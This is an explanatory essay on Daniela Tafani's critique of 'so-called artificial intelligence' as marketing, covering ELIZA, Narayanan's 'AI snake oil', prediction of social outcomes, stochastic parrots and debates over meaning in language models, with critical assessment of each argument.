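# Daniela Tafani on AI hype, "so-called artificial intelligence" and snake oil

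## Daniela Tafani and the critics she draws on, 1966 to 2021

Daniela Tafani is an Italian political philosopher who argues that much of what companies and the press say artificial intelligence (AI) can do is marketing. She usually calls it "so-called artificial intelligence" (translated from the Italian), to avoid accepting the claim that the systems are intelligent. She holds a fixed-term research post in political philosophy at the University of Pisa and teaches the ethics and politics of AI there, according to the university's profile *Daniela Tafani*. She studied Immanuel Kant before turning to AI. She published a book on virtue and happiness in Kant in 2006 and is vice-president of the Italian Society of Kantian Studies. In June 2024 the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, named her a Faculty Fellow. She publishes much of her work on AI in the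 *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, an open-access journal, and sits on its editorial board.

Tafani's argument is philosophical and political, and she relies on others for the technical part. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Tafani (2022) draws on a computer scientist alarmed by his own chatbot, an AI researcher annoyed with his colleagues, a philosopher who had doubted the field for decades, and a linguist. These critics were not all writing about the same kind of program.

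The older critics were writing about rule-based (or "symbolic") AI, in which a programmer writes out in advance everything the machine is to do. For example, a programmer might write a spam filter that discards any message containing the word "lottery". With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages that people have already labelled as spam or not spam, and a procedure adjusts the numbers in a statistical model until its output mostly matches the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can work out from the model what it is.

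A large language model is a machine-learning system first trained to predict text. Given "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next in the source text gets a higher probability. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Early versions based each prediction on five words or fewer. The Transformer, the design behind current models, can use far longer passages. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. Chatbots then go through further training, for instance on people's ratings of their answers.

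### ELIZA, wishful mnemonics and the monkey in the tree

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described his program ELIZA in 1966. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the heroine of Shaw's *Pygmalion*, whose teacher trains her to speak like a lady. ELIZA had two layers, a language analyser and a script with the rules for one kind of conversation. Its famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly returns a patient's statements as questions. The program looked for a keyword and rearranged the sentence around it. In an example from Weizenbaum, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, "I am blah" becomes "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" means.

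The reception of DOCTOR shocked Weizenbaum, and Tafani lists three reactions. Practising psychiatrists saw the program as a first step towards almost fully automatic therapy. Users became attached to it, including his secretary, who had watched him build it for months and who asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he proposed to examine the conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate secrets. In the University of St Andrews' summary *Joseph Weizenbaum*, the third reaction is instead the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, which Tafani treats as the overall result of the episode.

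The secretary's request for privacy shows less than its fame suggests, because a person may want privacy for a diary without supposing that the diary understands. The belief that a keyword trick amounted to comprehension is better evidence for Weizenbaum's conclusion that even educated people credit a technology they do not understand with wildly exaggerated powers. He also concluded that the public will then make decisions about the technology based on those imagined powers.

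Ten years later Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, found a similar habit among programmers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) he used the term "wishful mnemonics" for the practice of naming a program, or part of one, after the human faculty its programmer hopes it will have. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND then reads its output as understanding. If the routine had a serial number instead, the programmer would have to show from its behaviour that it understood anything. McDermott also predicted that such names would multiply, since a program called THINK will sooner or later acquire data structures called THOUGHTS.

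McDermott thought the programmers themselves were the most misled. He was scolding colleagues he considered responsible on the whole. Tafani accepts his diagnosis but adds a charge he did not make, that companies now use the same vocabulary on purpose because it sells.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, warned against the "first-step fallacy", which is to infer from a program's impressive result that it has covered part of the distance to human intelligence and that more of the same will cover the rest. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is higher up, but better climbing will never get it there. Dreyfus (2012) was still making this argument in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, half a century after the first such predictions. It is a good warning against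 extrapolating from a demonstration, but it cannot show by itself that a given technique won't lead to human intelligence. Some first steps do lead to the goal, and telling which ones requires evidence about the technique.

### Narayanan's talk and the Fragile Families Challenge

In a talk at MIT in November 2019, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan proposed a way to sort AI techniques. People downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times after he put them online, according to *AI Snake Oil*, the book he later wrote with Sayash Kapoor, which grew out of that response. Snake oil is an American name for a quack remedy. Narayanan's *How to recognize AI snake oil* opens with the example of software said to assess a job applicant's personality from body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, regardless of what the applicant says. He called it "an elaborate random number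 generator".

He argued that such products sell because "AI" is an umbrella term. Some of the technologies it covers have made remarkable and well-publicised progress, and companies can benefit from their prestige by giving unrelated products the same label. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, has nothing in common with a tool for predicting job performance. He therefore sorted applications by the kind of task.

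| Task | Verdict in 2019 | Examples | Narayanan's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Genuine, rapid progress | Face recognition, speech to text, diagnosis from medical scans | A right answer exists: two photographs show the same person or they do not |
| Automating judgement | Imperfect but improving | Spam and hate-speech detection, essay grading, content recommendation | Reasonable people disagree about the right answer, so some error will remain |
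| Predicting social outcomes | Fundamentally dubious | Reoffending, job performance, terrorist risk, children at risk | The future is not there to be read, and more data has brought no real improvement |

He did not mean the table as a ranking from good to bad, since face recognition worried him because it works. He also did not mean it to be complete. It has no row for programs that write text, which became the industry's main business a few years later.

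Narayanan's central claim about predicting social outcomes, which he presented as falsifiable, was that AI is not substantially better than scoring by hand with a few features. Part of his evidence concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses 137 features and was right 65% of the time (give or take 1 point). A simple statistical formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67% of the time (give or take 2), so the two were about equally accurate. Narayanan added that even the 65% probably overstates the tool's accuracy, since the records only show who was arrested again, and the tool may partly be predicting where the police look.

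This claim is comparative, and narrower than the talk's slogan that AI "can't predict social outcomes". Narayanan also noted that simple formulas often predict better than human experts, whose judgements vary from one day to the next. He therefore recommended a transparent points system, like the demerits on a driving licence. Tafani, who likens such predictions to astrology, wants institutions to stop making automated statistical decisions about people altogether.

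His main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, whose full results Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) published in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, with Narayanan among the many co-authors. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of American children born in large cities around 2000, with interviews and home visits at intervals from birth. By 2017 the researchers had collected the age-15 data but not released it, so they could test predictions against outcomes the teams could not look up. They gave every team 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. These were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether it had been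 evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. A total of 160 teams made valid submissions, many of them using machine learning.

The organisers scored each submission on families whose outcomes they had kept hidden, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ the average in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Narayanan reported that most people's intuition puts the answer somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average.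 At 0.05 the gain is under 3%.

For comparison, Salganik and colleagues built a standard regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy for it, when the child was nine. The best machine-learning models did only somewhat better, and many submissions did worse. The predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams all tended to miss the same families. For eviction, job loss and job training, these were mostly the families who had experienced the event, whom a welfare agency would be looking for.

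The design makes it hard to blame the result on one clumsy team or one poor method. How far the result generalises is unclear. Salganik and colleagues note that the study covers six outcomes, one survey and one group of people; the data also left out genetic and geographic information. In a later paper, *Large language models predict cognition and education*, researchers used language models to predict cognition and education from essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958, and did about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. Ability and schooling are more stable than an eviction, so the two findings are compatible, but together they count against any blanket claim that life outcomes can't be predicted.

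### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a program trained only on text cannot learn to understand it. They separate *form*, the marks or sounds of language, from *meaning*, which they define as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, so in their view a model cannot learn the relation between the two from that data, however much text is added.

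Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can send the sort of praise B used to send. A may be satisfied, because A supplies all the meaning. But Bender and Koller say the octopus fails when a bear attacks and A begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks.

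Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives usable advice. That counts against the prediction in their story that a learner without grounding in the world would fail at such requests, but it doesn't affect their argument from the definition of meaning. Their thesis also applies only to systems trained *only* on form, a limit that later quotations tend to omit. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that links text to photographs, or from program code accompanied by tests that state the correct output. The impossibility argument as they stated it therefore doesn't cover chatbots trained on images and human ratings.

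In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") extended the argument to the risks of ever larger models. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance. They argue that readers supply the coherence they see in the output. People make sense of one another's words by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same when there is no speaker.

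The phrase became so well known that it has partly obscured the rest of the paper, most of which would hold even if the models did understand. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure includes an automated search through many model designs; a single training run of BERT, a widely used Google model, needed about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also deny that a very large sample of the internet is representative. GPT-2's developers collected pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. One common filter threw out every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, which removed harmless pages by gay and transgender writers as well as pornography. Bender and colleagues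 wanted developers to collect no more text than they could document.

Their remaining warnings concern the effects of the text once it circulates. Models repeat and can amplify the prejudices in their sources, and extremists could use them to fill a recruitment forum with apparent sympathisers. Readers also trust fluent output too much. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A machine translation at least starts from an author who meant something, whereas a language model's text can enter a conversation with no person or organisation accountable for its truth.

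## 2022 to 2023: why she writes "so-called", and her case against predicting people

Each of these critics had described a mistake about one kind of program. In her 2022 article, Tafani combines these mistakes into a general account of why people overrate AI. She argues that the stories people hear about AI share three features with magical thinking. They treat machines as persons, show a result while hiding what produced it, and rely on the assumption that a machine can predict each individual's future.

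### Magical thinking and imposture

Tafani's account of treating machines as persons follows Freud, who described magic as the mistake of putting psychological laws in place of natural ones. She thinks the habit is almost irresistible, because people respond socially even to televisions and could stop only with constant reflection and a separate technical vocabulary for each kind of machine. The existing vocabulary reinforces the habit, because people now take metaphors such as "neural network" literally. People also compare the brain to a computer, which makes it seem natural to programme and manage human beings like machines. Tafani counts that idea among the ideologies that weaken workers' rights.

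Tafani argues that the usual explanation of machine learning lists cheap computing power, digital data and algorithms but leaves out minerals, energy and labour, much as a conjuror hides the preparation for a trick. Her example of hidden labour is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies pay people by the piece for small tasks that customers may think a computer is doing. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

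Her environmental examples are less precise. The lake of toxic waste she describes at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, comes from mining rare earths for all kinds of electronics. In *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a set of slides on the political properties of AI systems, she says that running a single language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is roughly Bender and colleagues' figure for an entire search through model designs. The environmental damage is real and companies do play it down, but imprecise examples weaken her argument against exaggeration.

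Tafani argues that the belief that the future can be read rests on the superstition that every connection means something. A machine-learning system picks up correlations of all kinds without distinguishing those that reflect a cause. She thinks the word "prediction" adds to the confusion, since a program that predicts the next word in a sentence isn't predicting the future.

Tafani separates the spontaneous habit of seeing persons in machines from sellers' deliberate use of that habit, which she calls "imposture". She repeated the charge in *Intelligenza artificiale e impostura. Magia, etica e potere* (2023). The charge is about intentions, and profiting from an error does not prove that sellers planned it. McDermott's colleagues fooled themselves even though they had nothing to sell. There is direct evidence of intent for particular products. A Tesla engineer, for example, testified that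 the company had staged a video promoting its self-driving software. For the industry as a whole, Tafani relies mostly on who pays for research and on a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". That report shows that Google managed its image, but not that it invented a fiction about minds.

### From AI to salami

If the name encourages the error, a plainer name should weaken it. Tafani takes her main example from *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022). Emily Tucker heads a privacy research centre at Georgetown University's law school, and her essay announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Where a newspaper might report that employers are using AI to analyse workers' emotions, Tucker would say that employers are using software whose sellers advertise that it can label workers' emotions from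 photographs and video. She would add that nobody outside knows how it does this because the sellers call the method a trade secret.

In the second version, "label" replaces "analyse", and a program can easily label something wrongly. The ability becomes an advertising promise, and the evidence is pictures of faces. A manager who read this version would ask for proof before buying.

Tafani says that, reworded this way, the idea of detecting emotions immediately looks like nonsense. A defender of the software might object that the rewording doesn't prove this, since a program that finds tumours sounds just as humble when described as labelling images, and such programs often work. The rewording shows that the claim needs evidence, but doesn't provide any. For emotion detection, the evidence is unfavourable to the sellers. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues,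 2019) reviewed the research and found that people express the same emotion with different facial movements, and different emotions with the same movement. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

In 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament, proposed renaming AI "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. Nobody would ask whether a salami has feelings or a personality, and Tafani thinks the acronym would have protected the public far better than "AI" did. On a mailing list run by the Nexa Center, Giacomo (2019) objected that "learning" was still too human a word and suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which gives the same acronym. Both versions keep "inferences",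 so even people trying to avoid mental words found it hard.

Tafani herself keeps the familiar term, so that readers know what she is talking about, and adds "so-called" or quotation marks. The phrase is in the subtitle of her May 2023 article *Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?* ("Systems out of control or outlaw products? So-called 'artificial intelligence' and the awakening of the law"). People who believe a system is out of control look for ways to control it, but if it is an unlawful product, the authorities can simply take it off the market.

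In September 2023 Tafani summarised the article's argument in *Etica*, a lecture on ethics. She argued that large companies had used the real successes of machine learning to sell other products under the "marketing formula" (translated) of AI. These products were sold for tasks that such systems cannot do or that are impossible for anyone. She named self-driving cars, systems that predict what individuals will do, and language generators.

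Self-driving cars have turned out to be a poor example. In 2022 Tafani wrote that driving on ordinary city streets requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most of what people can do. She cited crash tests by the American Automobile Association, but those tested driver-assistance systems, which need a human at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities.

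### The responsibility gap

The "awakening of the law" in the subtitle refers to American regulators. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, and three other agencies declared that existing laws apply to AI. Tafani agrees, and thinks the name "artificial intelligence" helps companies argue otherwise because it suggests that the machine itself has acted.

Andreas Matthias made the philosophical version of that argument in 2004, when he wrote of a "responsibility gap". A manufacturer cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and nobody else is to blame either. Tafani answers that the gap appears only to someone who pictures the machine as a person. If it is a data-processing technique, then under an old legal principle whoever takes its benefits also bears its burdens. In *Automaticamente illegali*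 ("Automatically illegal"), a short article of November 2022, she adopts the jurist Andrea Bertolini's view that everything is legally either a person or a thing, so every existing technology is a thing and, in law, a product. She does not think a human supervisor solves the problem, because a person who must step in within a fraction of a second can only serve as a scapegoat. She favours a proposal by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri to treat high-risk AI systems as illegal until the company shows that they are accurate, fair and lawful.

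This does not quite answer Matthias. The gap he describes comes from unpredictability, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that the machine was a thing, because negligence depends on what a careful maker could have foreseen. Strict product liability avoids this problem because the injured person has to show only a defect and the harm it caused, not that anyone was careless.

European law has moved in this direction. A new product liability directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. When Tafani posted news of the political agreement to the mailing list, Maurizio (2023), in *EU updates product liability regime to include, software, Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed it because it rules out treating an AI system as an agent. But the directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination and purely financial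 loss do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Job applicants and borrowers whom a scoring program has turned down, the people Tafani writes about most, would therefore get nothing from it and would have to rely on discrimination and data-protection law.

### The 2025 definition and the reply from history

In *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* ("Private governments and artificial intelligence", 2025), Tafani turns her distrust of the name "AI" into a definition, calling it a marketing expression for a family of different technologies. They have only one thing in common, which is that their makers, distributors or sellers present them as having human faculties, such as judgement, perception or creativity. The shared name leads the public to imagine a single humanlike subject, where there is only software running on computers.

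Tafani (2024), in *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell’intelligenza artificiale*, wrote that statistical systems had made some genuine progress since 2010, but that the technologies are called artificial intelligence "for marketing reasons" (translated). Others share her view of the term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that it refers to any coherent set of technologies, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) prefers "automated systems" as the general term for everything from spam filters to face recognition.

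The definition is at best incomplete as history. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal he wrote with three colleagues for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* quotes their conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four had no product to sell, and a field may take its name from a goal it has not reached, as astrobiology does when it studies life beyond the Earth without having found any. Still, the proposal asked for money, so the name helped to attract funds from the start.

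A definition of AI need not imply a mind either. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A judge can apply this without any opinion about consciousness, although "autonomy" and "infers" are the kind of words Tafani distrusts. In her earlier *L’«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* (2023) ("'Ethics' as a decoy"), she quoted a similar definition from the computer scientist Maurizio Gabbrielli, who says the field makes tools that can carry out tasks people normally associate with natural intelligence.

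That older definition is more useful for regulators. If a technology counts as AI only because its makers and sellers present it that way, a company could take a hiring program out of the category by changing its marketing. Tafani's argument is stronger for advertising, where the FTC also calls AI a marketing term and has warned companies against claiming abilities that no current system has.

### No better than astrology?

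Tafani's most testable claim, made in 2022, is that machine-learning systems cannot identify a person's character or predict their actions "any better than astrology can". In a double-blind test that the physicist Shawn Carlson published in 1985, astrologers tried to match each birth chart to one of three personality profiles. They were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Taken literally, then, Tafani's claim is that the systems do no better than chance.

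The comparison is often fair for judgments of character. She cites an investigation by the German journalists Elisa Harlan and Oliver Schnuck of a program that assessed job applicants from video. It rated the same person as much less conscientious when they wore glasses, so it was not measuring conscientiousness.

For future actions she relies on *Against Predictive Optimization* by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2022), with Narayanan as the fourth author. Predictive optimisation is their term for using machine learning to predict what an individual will do or undergo, and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential uses, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven objections applied to every one:

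- An accurate prediction does not show which action will help. A defendant who is likely to miss a hearing may need a text-message reminder and not a cell.
- The data measure a substitute for what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The people a system judges differ from the people in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Errors fall more heavily on some groups, and adjusting the model does not cure this.
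- People cannot effectively contest the score they receive.
- People who learn how the score works can game it.

Several of these would apply to an accurate system, and none is that the predictions are worthless. Tafani goes further than her source when she writes that the idea of predicting individuals' actions has no scientific basis.

The best-known evidence against her is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At that time, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests from 2008 to 2013, using the charges and the defendant's record and age.

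Such a model is hard to test because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing judges who received similar cases but differed in leniency. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to select which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. They estimated that using the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%.

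A horoscope couldn't do that, but the result comes from a simulation on old records and compares the model with judges, whose decisions vary a good deal. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) found that a short weighted checklist that people can apply in their heads also beat judges at bail decisions, and did about as well as machine learning using all the available data. This supports Narayanan's claim that complex models add little to simple scoring, but it doesn't support Tafani's case against predicting people, because the checklist itself predicts successfully.

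In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of data on software that warns schools which pupils may drop out. They found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk. To see whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for a risk label, who were otherwise almost alike. Graduation may have risen by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that the warnings had made no difference. They also argued that schools could target help just as efficiently by looking only at a pupil's school and district, because dropping out follows the inequality between places so closely.

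Newer work has the same two sides. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on Danish population records and predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years more accurately than existing methods. Death is not a decision, though, and illness leaves traces in the records. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied long-term unemployment in Germany and asked when better prediction is worth paying for. They found that once a system predicts moderately well, an agency can often do more good by helping more people than by improving its predictions.

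It is therefore wrong to say that predictions of people's future actions are "no better than astrology". Even the weak predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge beat guessing. Tafani is right that nobody can foresee what a particular individual will do. If 30 out of every 100 pupils with a certain score drop out, a school can use the score to estimate how many such pupils will drop out, but not to identify which ones.

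### When a prediction becomes a decision

*Do AI systems have politics?* (2024) presents Tafani's political objection, and she summarised the paper in her slides of that February. She starts by distinguishing between describing people and making decisions about them. Suppose skin colour predicts whom the police stop. This may be an accurate description, and she accepts that such statistics can help expose discrimination. But if the police use the prediction to choose whom to stop, they will stop the same people more often, and the new records will confirm the prediction.

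Not every prediction fulfils itself like this, because the effect depends on what the institution does with the score. A school that gives extra lessons to pupils it expects to drop out is trying to make its own prediction fail. If a court denies bail to a defendant it expects to miss a hearing, the jailed defendant cannot miss it, so the prediction goes untested and the records cannot show whether it was wrong.

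Tafani makes a separate argument from the rule of law, under which people should be able to know in advance which rules apply to them, and officials should judge them on relevant facts. She argues that a predictive system works like a law that is secret and retroactive. It can assign people to a group because of facts that have no bearing on their case, and that they could not have known would count. She takes the example of age from Wang and colleagues. A young defendant is more likely to reoffend than an old one, if only because they have more years left to live, but nobody would accept that as a reason to keep them in prison.

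Tafani's objection doesn't need the comparison with astrology, because it would also apply to a perfectly accurate system. The comparison even weakens the objection. In 2025 she wrote that predictive systems fail at their stated purpose and work perfectly at reproducing the status quo. They can reproduce it only because they reflect real regularities, such as the link between poverty and leaving school early, whereas a horoscope would treat rich and poor children alike.

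The objection is strong against an opaque model that helps to keep someone in jail, and weaker against a short, published list of relevant factors, which people can read beforehand and dispute afterwards. The AI Act is partly in line with her position. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows many other predictive systems under conditions. Tafani also reports a less technical alternative from Wang and colleagues. When an institution doesn't have enough of something for everyone who qualifies, and no simple calculation with relevant factors is available, it could hold a lottery among those people.

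## 2023 to 2024: language generators as stochastic parrots

Tafani argues that a chatbot's text lacks the connection with the truth that a prediction has. A prediction that a pupil will leave school early, for example, eventually turns out to be right or wrong. *Omini di burro. Scuole e università al Paese dei Balocchi dell’IA generativa* (Tafani 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. "Omini di burro" ("little butter men") refers to the buttery little coachman in *Pinocchio* who carries boys off to a land without schools. Tafani calls the systems "language generators" and counts "generative artificial intelligence" among McDermott's wishful mnemonics, because all software generates outputs from inputs.

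### What the user is really asking

Suppose someone asks a language generator "Who wrote *I promessi sposi*?" Tafani, adapting an argument by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, says that the user is really asking which words are most likely to follow this sequence, given how words are distributed in the training texts, and would most please users and raters. The program prints "Manzoni", which is correct, because many texts put Alessandro Manzoni's name beside the title and because raters prefer the right name. If the training texts barely mention a novel, the most likely continuation may be a plausible but wrong Italian name, given in the same confident tone.

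This is why Tafani rejects the word "hallucination" for false answers. She says the program produces false answers in exactly the same way as true ones, whereas the word suggests a lapse in someone who usually perceives things correctly. She had already made this point about image recognition in *A chi serve l’intelligenza artificiale* (Tafani, 2024). A classifier may label a photograph "aeroplane", and then "cat" after someone changes a single pixel. Both times, it has applied correlations between groups of pixels.

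Her examples of absurd output are advice to eat a rock a day, advice to glue the mozzarella to a pizza, and a recipe for a refreshing drink of bleach and ammonia. The first two don't fit her explanation very well, because the software did not invent the advice. Google's search summaries took the advice about rocks from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and the advice about glue from an old joke on Reddit, and presented both as serious. That is a failure of common sense, which Tafani also says these systems lack.

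The argument from a shared process also proves less than she wants. A weather model computes its wrong forecasts in the same way as its right ones, and farmers still use it. A model's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone can tell when. In *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues reported asking a model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. The model was much more likely to be wrong when its answers differed in meaning.

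A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced part of the mechanism in one of the company's models. By default, internal activity led the model to decline to answer, but familiar names set off other activity that switched this off. Some of the model's false answers were malfunctions of this mechanism, in which a name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model had no facts to go with it.

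### Bullshit, and software that writes "I"

Tafani prefers the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Tafani applies this to text that a program has "extruded" (translated) from probabilities and that therefore refers to neither truth nor justice. She concludes that such text is useful mainly for fraud, manipulation and propaganda, and otherwise for documents that nobody wants to write or intends to read. For example, one office uses a program to expand three points into two pages, and the recipient uses a program to shorten them again, with no guarantee of getting the same three points.

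Frankfurt's term "bullshit" describes a speaker's attitude, so it is as human a term as "hallucination". In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater address this problem by distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that a chatbot's output is at least soft bullshit. Tafani's version also avoids the problem if "bullshit" describes the text and the company that sells it as information is to blame.

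She thinks the companies also mislead people by design. When software writes "I" or "I'm sorry", people who don't know how it works explain it by analogy with their own ability to think and understand, as ELIZA's users did. She mocks an Italian internet festival for publishing an "interview" in which ChatGPT said it was happy that the interviewer had enjoyed the conversation. She adds that companies often rewrite a user's request before the model processes it, so the user doesn't see the actual "conversation".

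Some of this is unplanned, because a model trained on human writing will produce "I" as people do. But the company decides what to keep. It tells the raters what to reward, and it could replace the apology with "No reliable answer found". Telling people that they are using a program may not be enough, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was using one.

Tafani sums up by repeating that these systems are "stochastic parrots". She means that they have no access to meaning, that they don't reason, generalise or correct themselves, and that their text is always unreliable. Tests can show whether the other claims are true, but no test score could settle the claim about meaning, because it depends on what meaning is.

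### Can a parrot mean anything?

Tafani explained on the Nexa Center mailing list in February 2024 that the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the idiom of repeating something parrot-fashion, without understanding it, and has nothing to do with the bird. Andrea (2024), another member, agreed that the models produce language without thought, but objected that real parrots are complex living organisms and not stochastic at all.

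Tafani uses Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language. She accepts that models reproduce the relations between words found in texts, such as that Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, but she denies that such relations, however many, amount to meaning.

Readers thanked and praised Tafani in the comments under *Omini di burro*. Her most persistent critic is Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at her university who taught courses on language models for years before ChatGPT. In October 2023 Attardi, signing himself Beppe (2023), called the parrot definition superficial. He argued that models represent words as lists of numbers, that these place words with similar uses close together, and that this finally gives words a meaning that a machine can use. He added that teachers test students' understanding by asking questions,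 and that GPT-4 beat the average person on most such tests. Tafani replied that linguistics was not her field, but that anyone rejecting the parrot thesis would have to refute some basic principles in a textbook by Bender and Alex Lascarides, such as the principle that understanding language requires common sense. Attardi answered that linguists had debated meaning for centuries without settling it.

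Philosophers have offered better replies. One, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that the meaning of a word is largely its use. Nobody can point to what "although" or "justice" stands for, yet people learn both words from how others use them. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue instead from how names refer. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano know almost nothing about him, but they still refer to him because their use of the name traces back to people who knew him. A model's words also trace back to human use, so they may refer too. But on the usual theory, a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do, and whether a program can intend anything is part of the dispute.

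Bender answers by asking readers to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand, knowing no Thai, with every picture and every word in another language removed. After years of study they might continue a Thai sentence convincingly, but they still wouldn't know what it was about.

Experimental evidence contradicts part of this. Alexis Conneau and colleagues (2017) took one set of word vectors computed only from English text and another computed only from Spanish text, and lined them up by their shape, without a dictionary. The aligned vectors translated most common words correctly, though the method works less well for unrelated languages. So the pattern of relations among words carries a lot of information about what the words stand for. Bender could still say that the meaning comes from the person who already knows English.

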